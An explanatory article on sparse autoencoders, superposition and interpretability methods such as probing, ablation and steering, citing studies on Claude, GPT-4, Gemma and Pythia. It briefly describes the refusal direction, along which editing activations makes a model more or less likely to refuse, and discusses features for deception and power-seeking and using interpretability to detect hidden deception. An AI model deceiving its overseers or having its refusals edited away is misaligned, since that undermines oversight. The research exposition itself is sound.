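# Sparse autoencoders and the refusal direction: what they show about the inside of language models

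## Activations, directions and sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one to break that activity into parts they can interpret. The SAE takes the thousands of numbers a language model computes for a word at some stage of processing and rewrites them as a short list of active features. Many features correspond to something recognisable in the text, such as computer code or a mention of Shakespeare. Researchers can then switch a feature off, turn it up, or trace its effects through the rest of the model.

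The refusal direction comes from related work that doesn't require an SAE. In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues reported that a single direction in a chat model's internal activity governs whether the model refuses a request. Researchers can make the model more or less likely to refuse by editing its activity along that direction.

Sparse autoencoders and the refusal direction both belong to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain what a neural network does by the computations inside it. Developers choose how a language model learns but not what it learns, and its answers alone are not enough to establish what it has learned. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, point out that two models can give identical outputs while one relies on a rule that generalises and the other on a brittle shortcut. Only examining their internal computations could distinguish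 the two models before the shortcut fails.

### From tokens to activations

A language model cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers of fixed length) for each of them. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. The vector that the model holds for one token at one layer is an activation. Nearly all current language models are transformers, and in a transformer a layer does not overwrite the activation it receives. It computes an update and adds it, so every token carries a running sum from the bottom of the stack to the top. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Leaving out some rescaling, each layer adds two updates:

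$$h' = h + \mathrm{Attn}(h), \qquad h_{\text{next}} = h' + \mathrm{MLP}(h')$$

The attention update carries information between tokens. An attention layer has several heads that work in parallel. For a given token, a head compares that token's "query" vector with the "key" vectors of the tokens it can draw on, converts the results into weights that sum to one, and uses those weights to average the tokens' "value" vectors.

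The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) update processes each token separately. It multiplies the token's activation by a matrix to get a longer list of numbers, then applies a nonlinear function to each number. One such function is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The entries of this longer list are called neurons. A second matrix then brings the list back to the activation's original length.

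Because each layer only adds to the activation, the activation at layer 20 equals the token's starting vector plus the outputs of all the attention and MLP layers up to that point. Researchers can therefore examine what one component added, which would be much harder in a network that replaced its state at every step.

They can also measure how far an activation extends along a given direction, meaning a vector of length one. To do this they take the dot product, multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding the results. For example, the activation (3, 4) extends 3 along the direction (1, 0). Along (0.6, 0.8) it extends 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5, which is its whole length, because it points in exactly that direction. Real activations have thousands of entries, but the arithmetic is the same.

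Directions matter because of the linear representation hypothesis, which is that a model stores a concept (a human-readable property, such as "this text is in French") as a direction, and that the activation's length along that direction tracks how strongly the concept is present. The strong version is that an activation is entirely a sum of such directions, each with its own strength, while the weak version is only that some concepts are stored this way.

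Much evidence supports the weak version, but there is at least one solid counterexample to the strong one. Researchers have found language models that represent the days of the week as a circle, which takes two dimensions, and use the circle to do arithmetic with days. A model trained on the board game Othello stores pieces as "mine" or "the opponent's", and simple directions separate the two. Researchers first thought that its record of the board was nonlinear, because no direction separated black pieces from white.

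### Why neurons gave way to directions

Early work looked for concepts in single neurons. Neurons are a natural place to start because ReLU acts on each one separately, whereas nothing singles out the individual entries of the residual stream in this way. If every neuron stood for one concept, researchers could interpret a network by labelling its neurons and reading the connections between them. But many neurons respond to unrelated inputs; the same neuron may become active for pictures of cats and for pictures of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

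The best-known explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a model stores more concepts than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. A space of *n* dimensions can hold only *n* mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *almost* perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with *n*. If the model represents concepts with these directions, each neuron helps represent many concepts and so looks polysemantic.

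*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) illustrates the trade-off with three colours in two dimensions. If a network spaces red, green and blue evenly around a circle, 120 degrees apart, the dot product of any two is −0.5. When only red is present, at strength 1, reading along the three directions gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5. ReLU turns the two negative numbers into zero, so the network recovers the input perfectly despite having one dimension too few. When red and green are both present at strength 1, the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so both colours come back at half strength. Overlap therefore causes little error when concepts rarely occur together, and most concepts are absent from most text.

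In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage and colleagues showed that training produces such arrangements on its own. Their networks compressed a list of features *x* into a narrower layer, $h = Wx$, and reconstructed it as $x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b)$. When the features were sparse (rarely active), the trained networks represented more features than the layer had dimensions and arranged them as triangles, pentagons and other regular figures. The shift into superposition was abrupt. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) describes the same effect using the matrix $W^\top W$, whose off-diagonal entries measure how much the features interfere with each other. These entries are small when little compression is needed and grow substantially as more features share the space.

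The drawbacks of this overlap depend on how the network reads its features back. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that a purely linear readout needs a width nearly quadratic in the number of active features if it has to work for every combination of them. A nonlinear readout can suppress small interference, but it also shrinks the true values.

None of this proves that large language models use superposition. Elhage and colleagues themselves found it "very unclear" what to generalise from toy networks to real ones, and four years later Barez and colleagues still list superposition as a hypothesis, because polysemantic neurons can arise without it. SAEs need activations to be at least roughly sums of a few directions from a large set, but they do not strictly depend on superposition.

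### How a sparse autoencoder works

SAEs are based on an older idea called sparse coding. In the 1990s Olshausen and Field represented each photograph of a natural scene as a sum of a few basic patterns, and the patterns resembled what cells in the primary visual cortex respond to. The set of available patterns is called a dictionary, and it usually has more entries than the signal has dimensions. The same signal can then be written in many ways, and sparse coding looks for one that uses few entries. Classical methods search separately for each signal, which is too slow for the activations of a language model. An SAE instead learns a function that produces the entries in one pass.

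To train one, researchers run a large body of text through a model whose weights stay fixed and record the activations at one place, say the residual stream after a chosen layer. Each recorded activation *h* then goes through two steps. The encoder multiplies it by a matrix, adds an offset and applies ReLU:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}})$$

The result *z* is the sparse code. It is commonly between two and sixteen times as long as *h*, and after training nearly all of its entries are zero for any given token. The decoder rebuilds the activation from whatever is left:

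$$\hat h = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i z_i d_i$$

Here $d_i$ is the fixed direction for entry *i* of the dictionary, and $z_i$ is its strength for this token. Together they make up an SAE feature, which many papers call a latent.

Training adjusts the encoder and the decoder to make the following loss as small as possible on average:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h - \hat h\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|$$

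The first term is the squared reconstruction error, which measures the part of the activation that the SAE fails to rebuild. The second is the sparsity penalty, or L1 penalty, and λ sets its weight. Penalising the *count* of active features would be more direct, but the count usually stays the same when a feature's strength changes slightly, so it has zero gradient almost everywhere and gradient descent can't minimise it.

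This procedure uses no labels. Researchers name the features afterwards, typically by giving a language model the passages where a feature is most active and asking what they have in common. *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Hussein, Raval and colleagues, 2025) maps 16,384 features from Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma models. A large share of these features dealt with programming, which probably reflects the training data.

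If the dictionary holds the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), the SAE can write the activation (3, 4) as 3 times the first plus 4 times the second, or as 5 times the third. Both versions have zero reconstruction error. With λ = 0.1, the penalty is 0.1 × (3 + 4) = 0.7 for the two-feature version and 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 for the one-feature version, so training favours using the single direction.

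Merging the two features is often desirable. If activations along (0.6, 0.8) keep turning up, they may well have a common cause, which one feature describes better than two. But the loss depends only on the activations. If the 3 and the 4 came from two separate concepts that happen to occur together in the text, their sum would be the same, and merging them would lower the loss just as much.

The penalty also makes the SAE underestimate a feature's strength, an effect researchers call shrinkage. Suppose the SAE uses the direction (0.6, 0.8) at strength *s*. The loss is then (5 − *s*)² + 0.1*s*, which is smallest at *s* = 4.95. Reducing the strength from 5 to 4.95 adds 0.0025 to the error but takes 0.005 off the penalty. In this simple case the reduction is 0.05 whatever the true strength, so it hardly matters for a strong feature but removes any feature weaker than 0.05.

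Training could also lower the penalty without increasing sparsity, by lengthening the decoder's direction. If the direction grew to (1.2, 1.6), a strength of 2.5 would rebuild the activation at half the penalty. Designers usually prevent this by fixing every decoder direction at length one.

Several variants of the SAE respond to such faults:

- Gated SAEs use one part of the encoder to decide whether a feature is active and another to estimate its strength, so the pressure towards sparsity no longer drags the strength down.
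- JumpReLU SAEs learn a threshold for each feature, set everything below it to zero and pass everything above it through at full size.
- TopK SAEs drop the penalty and keep only the *k* largest entries for each token, with *k* commonly between 32 and 150.
- Matryoshka SAEs nest smaller dictionaries inside larger ones and train them to rebuild the activation at each size, as a counterweight to the tendency of large dictionaries to break broad concepts into narrow ones.

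No SAE variant is best in every respect. Barez and colleagues report that JumpReLU gives the best reconstruction for a given sparsity but needs the most tuning, and that improvements on these measures do not reliably improve performance on the tasks people want SAEs for. In a poorly tuned SAE, between 10 and 50 per cent of the features may be dead, meaning they never or almost never become active.

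Even an SAE that reconstructed activations perfectly would describe only a state of the model, not the computation that led to it. A related method, the transcoder, instead approximates what a layer computes.

### Observing and intervening

Bereska and Gavves (2024) reviewed the field's methods, including SAEs, in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety A Review* and offered two definitions of a feature. In the first, features are the fundamental units of a network's representations, which cannot be broken down into simpler independent factors. In the second, they are what a network would assign to individual neurons if it had enough neurons. A circuit is a part of the network that consists of features and the weights connecting them.

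Both definitions of a feature are demanding, though neither requires that a human can understand the feature. They also can't be tested directly, since the second refers to a hypothetical larger network that nobody can inspect, so an entry in an SAE's dictionary is at best a candidate feature.

Bereska and Gavves also sorted methods by whether they observe a model or intervene in it, and they classed SAEs as observational. An SAE finds structure in activations that the model has already produced. To learn whether that structure affects the model's output, researchers have to intervene and see whether the output changes. Four techniques recur in this literature, of which one observes the model and three intervene in it.

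A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on activations to detect a labelled property, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense. High accuracy shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it.

Ablation means removing a feature or a direction from the activations to see how the output changes. Depending on the experiment, researchers replace the removed value with zero, an average over many inputs, or the value from another input.

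Steering adds a direction to the activations, or raises the strength of a feature, to see what changes. The direction does not have to come from an SAE. A common choice is the difference-in-means, which is the average activation on one set of prompts minus the average on a contrasting set.

Activation patching copies an activation from a model's run on one prompt into its run on another. For example, a model given a prompt about the Eiffel Tower may answer "Rome" instead of "Paris" after one activation is copied in from a run on a sentence about the Colosseum. Copying from a run that shows a behaviour into one that lacks it finds activations sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying in the opposite direction finds activations necessary for it.

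In their review, Bereska and Gavves recommended using the two kinds of method together, first separating the features with an SAE and then patching or ablating them to test their causal importance. They hoped that interpretability might reveal deception that a model's behaviour conceals, warn of new capabilities before they fully appear, and screen models before, during and after training. They were also optimistic about SAEs in particular, and cited mathematical results on when autoencoders recover the true factors behind a set of data as support for the idea that SAEs can do so in language models.

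The doubts raised in the same review have held up. Too many papers relied on a few handpicked examples or on toy models. SAEs were hard to judge because nobody has a list of the true features to compare them with. In the "hydra effect", other components take over the work of one that researchers have ablated, which makes the ablated component look less important than it was. Bereska and Gavves also worried that training might produce models whose internals make the tools give misleading results, and that overrating the tools would lead to misplaced trust.

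### How the field describes itself in late 2026

Barez and colleagues are more guarded in their November 2026 survey. Their central question is whether understanding how models work makes the models safer. They write that many studies assume it does, and that this assumption "is in fact largely untested".

Barez and colleagues define a feature as a geometric structure in activation space that predicts the presence of a concept and is causally relevant to it. This definition replaces the earlier requirement that a feature be indivisible with a requirement of causal relevance, which is easier to check. It also allows a concept to have several features. The survey uses refusal as an example. Finding a direction that steers a model towards or away from refusing does not show that this direction is the model's only representation of refusal, or a complete one.

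Barez and colleagues describe a field split over its goals and distinguish six orientations. The two furthest apart are pragmatic and ambitious interpretability. Pragmatic researchers look for interventions that help now, such as monitoring and steering, even without a complete explanation of the model. Ambitious researchers want that explanation and accept the effort it requires. SAEs can serve both goals, but the survey gives them a narrower role than the earlier review did. They suit exploration, when researchers want to find out which features exist. When researchers already know which concept they are looking for, probes and other supervised methods are more direct.

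In their survey, Barez and colleagues argue that safety analyses should state openly how much of the model they cover. In their hypothetical example, an analysis that examines 30 per cent of a model's computations and finds no deception circuit cannot rule one out in the other 70 per cent. Using an SAE adds a further gap, because it is a substitute for the model's activity and may reconstruct the activations through different computations from the model's own. Barez and colleagues conclude that interpretability should be one layer of defence among several, and they name evaluation as the field's most pressing open problem.

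### Four claims about a feature

Much of the trouble with evaluating SAEs comes from confusing different claims about a feature. Suppose an SAE has a feature that becomes active on angry customer reviews. One researcher shows that the label "angry customer reviews" fits, and another uses the feature to make a model's replies more polite. A third concludes that the model uses the feature to judge sentiment, but the first two results do not establish this.

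*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) reviews 138 studies and separates four claims about a feature: that it has a clear meaning (semantic interpretability), that it is useful (behavioural utility), that it plays a real role in the model's computation (mechanistic faithfulness), and that it is a basic unit of the model (recoverability). Some of these can be true of a feature when others are false, so each needs its own test.

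A feature with a clear meaning should have a label that predicts where it is active in text that wasn't used to choose the label. That text should include hard negatives, which are passages that resemble the concept but aren't examples of it, such as a scene by Marlowe for a feature labelled "Shakespeare". A label based on the feature's strongest examples is weak evidence of a clear meaning, because readers can find a theme in almost any handful of passages. A good label should also distinguish the feature from its neighbours, since an accurate description can fit a dozen unrelated features equally well.

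How useful an SAE feature is depends on the task and the alternatives. For detection, the fair comparison is with a probe trained on the original activations using the same labelled examples. For controlling the model's output, the fair comparison is with a direction computed straight from the activations, such as a difference-in-means, and it has to include side effects on the model's other abilities. Without such a comparison, a success shows that the feature works but not whether the SAE contributed anything.

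Showing that a feature plays a real role in the computation requires more than one kind of intervention. Ablating or raising the feature should change the output in the way the proposed mechanism predicts, and researchers have to rule out the SAE's reconstruction error as the cause of the change. Even then, the edit may work through a pathway that the model never uses on its own. Ablating a feature that the model does use may also change nothing if the model has redundant pathways. Lamsiyah and colleagues therefore ask researchers to test the alternative pathways and the dependencies that the explanation asserts between features. A feature that fails these tests can still be useful for controlling the model.

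The strongest claim about a feature is that it is a basic unit, and this is also the hardest claim to test. Researchers can test it properly only on artificial data generated from a known dictionary, by checking whether the SAE recovers that dictionary up to the order and scale of its entries. Real language models have no known dictionary to compare against, and low reconstruction error is not a substitute, because different dictionaries can reconstruct the same activations equally well. Researchers can still get partial evidence, mainly by retraining the SAE with a different random initialization or dictionary size and seeing which features reappear. A feature that does not reappear is a poor candidate for a basic unit, but reappearing is only weak evidence, because every run uses the same data and loss and the runs could share the same error.

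## What reading text shows about SAE features

To find out what an SAE feature stands for, researchers usually run a large body of text through the model and read the passages where the feature is active. A feature is specific to a concept if the concept is usually present when the feature is active. It is sensitive to the concept if the feature is usually active when the concept is present. A feature for Arabic script could be highly specific and still be inactive on half of all Arabic text.

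### The first readable dictionaries

Two groups reported readable SAE features in language models within weeks of each other in autumn 2023. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) at Anthropic studied a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. Many of the neurons were hard to interpret, including one that responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The researchers trained SAEs on 8 billion activations from this layer, using dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features, and looked most closely at one with 4,096.

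They began with concepts that a simple program can recognise, so that they could measure how well a feature matched a concept without relying on anyone's judgement. Arabic script makes up 0.13 per cent of the training tokens, but it made up 81 per cent of the tokens on which one feature was active. That share rose from 25 per cent where the feature was barely active to 98 per cent where it was strongly active. The feature was less reliable at picking up all the Arabic text. In a random sample it missed the common prefix "al-" five times, and a second Arabic feature was active in exactly those places.

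A feature can also score low because the test is flawed. For a feature that responded to DNA sequences, the program counted only unbroken strings of the letters A, C, G and T as DNA. Bricken and colleagues examined a sample of cases where the program and the feature disagreed, and in all but two the feature was active on real DNA that the program had missed, such as sequences containing spaces.

Bricken and colleagues chose these features because they were easy to check. To judge the typical feature, one of them rated samples from 162 features and neurons without knowing which were which. The scale ran to 14 and covered the rater's confidence in an interpretation, how specific it was, and how well it fitted both the activating text and the output tokens that the feature made more likely. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, where 0 means that the rater could not form a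 hypothesis. However, this result comes from one rater, who was also an author, and leaves out 460 features that were never or almost never active.

### Automated labelling

Nobody can rate millions of features by hand. Earlier in 2023 Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had used language models to write and score explanations of neurons, and Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, applied the procedure to SAE features. Their main subject was Pythia-70M, a small open model with six layers. For each feature they did the following:

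1. They took a 64-token fragment from each of 50,000 lines of web text and recorded how active the feature was on every token, rescaled to whole numbers from 0 to 10.
2. They picked out the 20 fragments with the strongest activity, showed five of them to GPT-4 with the numbers attached, and asked it when the feature becomes active. The answer was the label.
3. They gave the label to GPT-3.5 with ten other fragments, five with strong activity and five random, and asked it to predict the feature's activity on each token.
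4. They computed the correlation between the predicted and the actual activity. This was the label's score.

A score of 1 means that the predictions rose and fell exactly with the feature's activation, and a score near 0 means that the label didn't help predict it. Scores varied widely among the first five features in one dictionary. The label "Instances of the letter 'W' and words beginning with 'w'" scored 0.55, and a label about the number 5 scored 0.57. Labels about parts of personal names and legal terms scored 0.33 and 0.19. "Actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11, which means the predictions tended slightly in the wrong direction.

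Cunningham and colleagues compared SAE features with the individual entries of the residual stream, with random directions, and with directions from two older statistical methods, principal component analysis and independent component analysis. SAE features scored far higher in the early layers. By layer 4 independent component analysis had caught up, and in the last layer the SAE had almost no advantage. SAEs may work less well there, or late features may be easier to describe by their effect on the output, which this procedure ignores.

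The choice of passages in step 3 strongly affects the score. Bricken and colleagues warn that many polysemantic neurons seem to have one clear meaning if researchers read only the strongest examples. A neuron that responds to both Korean text and web requests could easily have Korean text in all of its top twenty passages. Their human rater and automated test therefore both sampled the whole range of activity, from barely active to maximal.

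Random text has the opposite problem. If a feature is active on one token in 100,000, the label "never active" is right for the other 99,999. When Bricken and colleagues reweighted their test to match ordinary text, many features' scores fell close to zero. Almost all of the weight went to passages where the feature was inactive, so a few false positives were enough to ruin a label's score.

Using a mixture of strong and random passages avoids both problems, but the test is often too easy. Random web text contains little Arabic and even less DNA, so even a vague label will separate the two groups. Bricken and colleagues therefore added near misses (hard negatives). Of the 60 passages in their automated test, 20 contained the tokens on which the feature was most active, but in other contexts. For a feature that is active on "the" in writing about machine learning, the near misses might contain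 "the" in recipes or novels, so the label "the word 'the'" would fail because it is too broad.

Lamsiyah and colleagues consider a label only moderately supported if it predicts activity on unseen passages but has not passed harder tests of this kind. Most published labelling scores are moderate evidence by this standard.

### Features in large models

Results from the one-layer model did not show whether the method would work on a model that people use. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's mid-sized commercial model. They trained three SAEs on the residual stream halfway through the model, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token. The share of dead features was 2 per cent in the smallest SAE and 65 per cent in the largest.

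Many of the features were more abstract than anything in the one-layer model. A feature for the Golden Gate Bridge was active on descriptions of the bridge in several languages and on photographs of it, although the SAE was trained only on text. When Templeton and colleagues held this feature at ten times its normal maximum activation, Claude described itself as the bridge.

Templeton and colleagues' best evidence about what features mean comes from inputs they wrote by hand to distinguish between similar interpretations. One feature became active on the misspelled variable "rihgt" in a short Python program. It was also active on the same mistake in C and Scheme, so it was not specific to Python. It was not active when "rihgt" appeared in English directions for a walk, so it was not a general feature for typing errors. It also responded to division by zero and to invalid inputs, where nothing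 is misspelled. They concluded that it represents a broad range of errors in code, though probably not all of them.

Another feature was active on the names of functions that add numbers. It responded to a function called "bar" when the program defined "bar" as addition, but not when the program defined it as multiplication. It also responded when "bar" only called another function that did the addition. The token is the same in every case, so the feature must depend on the earlier code.

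Templeton and colleagues also had Claude 3 Opus rate how well about 1,000 activating passages fitted the label for each of four hand-picked features. Passages that strongly activated a feature nearly always fitted its label, but those that weakly activated it fitted less well. For example, the bridge feature responded faintly to other San Francisco landmarks. These ratings measure only specificity. They found sensitivity much harder to measure, because it requires an unbiased supply of text about the concept, and a feature may stand for something narrower than its label.

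The dictionaries were also incomplete. Claude could name every London borough, but even the largest dictionary had features for only about 60 per cent of them. Whether a concept had its own feature depended closely on how often it appeared in the training text. Templeton and colleagues estimate that capturing a concept mentioned once in a billion tokens would take a dictionary with about a billion live features. A missing feature is therefore poor evidence that the model lacks the concept, which it may represent through a combination of broader features.

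The features that drew the most attention concerned safety. Templeton and colleagues found features for security flaws and backdoors in code, flattery, bias, deception, power-seeking and biological weapons. Some of these labels sound more dramatic than the passages behind them. The strongest examples for "treacherous turns" include a company that changes its terms after an acquisition and a platform that brings in advertising once it dominates its market. Any model trained on a wide range of text will represent betrayal. Templeton and colleagues make the same point about lying when they distinguish knowing about lies from being able to lie and from actually lying. They say their work does not show that any of the features are useful for safety.

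Within weeks, OpenAI reported a comparable effort in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), for which Leo Gao and colleagues trained a TopK SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4. When they replaced GPT-4's activations with the SAE's reconstruction, its predictions were only as good as those of a model trained with about a tenth of the computing power. An SAE can therefore have many readable features and still miss much of the information that the model's predictions depend on.

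Outside researchers could not inspect Claude or GPT-4 in this way, and training SAEs on every layer of a large model is expensive. Publicly released SAEs solved much of this problem by letting independent groups test the claims about SAE features on models that anyone can download. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope (2024) contains more than 400 SAEs for the Gemma 2 models, and Llama Scope (2024) has 256 for Llama 3.1 8B. Gemma Scope 2, from December 2025, covers the Gemma 3 models up to 27 billion parameters and adds transcoders.

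### Models with random weights

A readable feature might reflect the text rather than anything the model has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. Some copies had the weights from before training. For others, they drew new weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones, either throughout the model or everywhere except in the vectors that represent tokens at its input and output.

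They scored the labels by "fuzzing", which takes less compute than predicting every activation. A language model receives a label and passages with some tokens marked, and judges whether the feature is active on the marked tokens. The score is the probability that the model ranks a correctly marked passage above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5.

In many settings, especially in the larger models, the trained and random versions got similar scores. As a further control, Heap and colleagues fed a trained model fresh random noise in place of each token's vector, so a word had a different vector each time it appeared. The scores then fell almost to chance. The labelling procedure can therefore detect a lack of structure, but it also finds structure in the random models.

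The structure probably comes from the text. Suppose a token's vector is a sum of a few directions, $x = Dz$, where the columns of *D* are the directions and *z* is a list with few non-zero entries. Multiplying by a random matrix *W* gives $Wx = (WD)z$. This changes the directions but not *z*, so an SAE may still be able to find *z*. A transformer also has nonlinear steps, but in toy experiments by Heap and colleagues, a random two-layer network preserved such structure and sometimes seemed to add to it. They do not claim to know whether preserving structure or adding to it matters more in the full models.

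Features from trained and random models did differ in what they responded to. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. In trained models the spread increased from layer to layer, as expected if later features are more abstract. In random models it was generally lower and did not increase, because many features responded to only one or a few tokens. A feature that responds only to the word "file" is easy to label, which raises its score.

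Bricken and colleagues had already encountered this problem in 2023, when they shuffled the weights of their one-layer model and trained an SAE on the result. The appendix to *Towards Monosemanticity* reports that the random model's features had the higher median automated score, although Heap and colleagues cite the experiment as one in which automated scores separated the trained model from the random one. The random model's median was higher because, again, it had more single-token features. Among the remaining features, the trained model's scored higher, and the random model's scored about as badly as polysemantic neurons.

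This breakdown is the best reply to the random-weight result, and Heap and colleagues largely accept it. They say that SAEs may well find learned features in trained models, but that the average score fails to show it. They also cite earlier work on chess in which SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained models than from random ones. Chess may be an easier test, because a concept such as a knight fork doesn't correspond to a single token the way many concepts in language do.

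### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained model and restricted the SAE instead. Their main experiments used Gemma 2 2B and dictionaries of 73,728 features. In one version, they fixed the decoder's directions at random values and trained the rest of the SAE. In a second, they fixed the encoder's directions, so that chance largely determined which texts activated each feature. In the third, "soft-frozen" version, each decoder direction could move during training but had to keep a cosine similarity (the dot product of two unit vectors) of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

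GPT-4o-mini wrote labels for 200 features from each SAE. For each feature, it then used the label to sort 100 unseen passages by whether they activated the feature, which half of them did. It was right 90 per cent of the time for the ordinary SAE and 88 per cent for the soft-frozen one. The two SAEs also scored similarly on other standard tests, including one that edits facts through the features.

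A soft-frozen SAE still learns a lot, so this result is less damaging to SAEs than it sounds. A unit vector with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a component of length 0.6 perpendicular to that starting point, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two unrelated directions in this model's 2,304-dimensional activations typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so 0.6 is a large movement towards whatever the data contain. The encoder was also free to learn.

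The fully frozen versions did clearly worse on most measures. At the same sparsity, an ordinary JumpReLU SAE explained 85 per cent of the variance in the activations, the soft-frozen version explained 79 per cent, and the versions with a frozen decoder or encoder explained about 60 per cent. With a frozen encoder, only about 30 per cent of the features had labels that were right more than 70 per cent of the time.

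The result still matters, because Korznikov and colleagues also noticed that ordinary SAEs tend to keep their directions near the random starting point while the loss falls. If so, a good labelling score is weak evidence that an SAE has found the particular directions the model uses, since many nearby dictionaries would have scored equally well. The test was also lenient, because its inactive passages were random text with no deliberate near misses. A harder test might show a difference between the two SAEs. Korznikov and colleagues present their work as a criticism of how the field evaluates SAEs, not as a rejection of SAEs.

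The two controls show that an average labelling score doesn't prove that a model learned its features or that an SAE found the right ones. They are much weaker evidence against careful studies of single features. Random weights can explain why a feature responds to the word "file", but they don't explain well why one tracks whether "bar" adds or multiplies.

Even for the addition feature, reading text shows only that the feature's activity follows the concept on the passages researchers tried. It does not show whether the model uses the feature. The random models contain many features with accurate labels but predict text very badly, so an accurate label alone does not show that a feature is useful to the model. Bricken and colleagues point out that an SAE receives no information about how the rest of the model uses the activations. So if changing a feature alters the output as its label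 would lead us to expect, the SAE cannot have learned that agreement from the text.

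## What an edit to a single feature can prove

Researchers can use a feature's label to predict the model's output as well as which text will activate the feature. If a feature stands for the Golden Gate Bridge, raising its activation should make the model write about the bridge, as happened with Claude. To test such a prediction, researchers change one feature and compare the model's output before and after. They usually compare logits, the scores a model gives every possible next token before converting them into probabilities.

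If the logits change when a feature is edited, the edit caused the change. Showing that the feature itself was responsible takes more work, and showing that the model uses the feature this way without the edit takes still more.

### Keeping the reconstruction error

The first complication is that an SAE never rebuilds an activation exactly. Write *D* for the matrix of decoder directions, *b* for the decoder's offset and *e* for the reconstruction error, so that *h* = *b* + *Dz* + *e*. The obvious way to edit a feature is to change the code from *z* to *z'* and give the model *b* + *Dz'* in place of *h*. But this also deletes *e*. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend putting it back:

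$$h' = b + Dz' + e = h + D(z' - z)$$

Suppose the activation is (3, 4, 1) and the SAE rebuilds it as (3, 4, 0), using the direction (1, 0, 0) at strength 3 and (0, 1, 0) at strength 4. The error is (0, 0, 1). Suppose also that the later layers compute some token's logit as the first entry plus five times the third. A researcher now removes the first feature:

| What the later layers receive | Activation | Logit |
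|---|---|---|
| Original activation | (3, 4, 1) | 8 |
| Reconstruction, unedited | (3, 4, 0) | 3 |
| Reconstruction without the feature | (0, 4, 0) | 0 |
| Original activation without the feature | (0, 4, 1) | 5 |

Replacing the original activation with the edited reconstruction lowers the logit by 8, but editing the feature accounts for only 3 of that. The other 5 come from omitting the reconstruction error, even though that error is small compared with the activation.

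Another solution is to compare the edited reconstruction with the unedited one, which also gives 3 here. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) measures the effects of single features this way. In a real model the two methods can give different results, because the later layers are nonlinear and the second method runs them on a reconstruction that leaves out the error term.

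When the SAE's reconstruction error is kept, ablating one feature subtracts its direction, multiplied by its strength, from the activation. The SAE supplies the direction and the amount, but otherwise this is an ordinary edit to the activation.

### Controls for a sound edit

Almost any large enough change to an activation will alter the output, so researchers need to repeat the edit with random features, making changes of about the same size. Most features in a sparse dictionary are inactive on any given token, so ablating a random one usually subtracts nothing. A fair control feature is active on the same tokens as the original feature, and about as strongly.

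The replacement value matters too. Zero is a common value for an SAE feature, while ten times its normal maximum never occurs in ordinary text. The safest choice is a value that the feature takes on a comparable real prompt. Even then, the new value and the other features' values may together produce an activation that the model never would, and keeping the reconstruction error does not prevent this.

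Researchers should also measure side effects. If removing a feature stops a model from naming capital cities, the edit may have damaged the model's knowledge of geography or its ability to answer any question. Finally, Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend a null edit, in which researchers run the whole procedure without changing any feature. If the output still changes, the procedure itself caused the change.

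### Features for known and unknown names

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for features that signal whether a model can recall facts about a named person or thing. They took basketball players, films, cities and songs from the database Wikidata and asked Gemma 2 models for facts about them, such as a player's birthplace. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and discarded the rest.

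For each feature in the Gemma Scope SAEs, they then compared how often it was active on the last token of known and unknown names. They selected the features that best separated the two groups in the category where each feature did worst, which ruled out features that worked for only one category, such as films. The best features were in the middle layers. The unknown-name feature in Gemma 2 2B was active on an invented player called Wilson Brown, on "20 Angry Men" and on the misspelling "Michael Joordan".

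Ferrando and colleagues edited the chat version of the model, using SAEs trained on the base version. They asked it 100 questions about unknown names and counted how often it declined to answer for lack of information. When they raised the unknown-name feature, it declined almost every time, and it also declined to answer a question about a well-known basketball player. Raising the known-name feature made it decline slightly less often. For example, the unedited model declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, but the edited one invented an answer.

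As a control, they raised ten random features in the same layer by the same amount. This control is essential because the vector they added was about twice as long as the activation. An addition this large shows what the direction can do to the model, but not how much it does at normal strength.

Their other edit is better evidence about normal use. They changed the model's weights so that no component could write anything along the unknown-name direction, and the model declined far less often. Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B showed similar but weaker effects.

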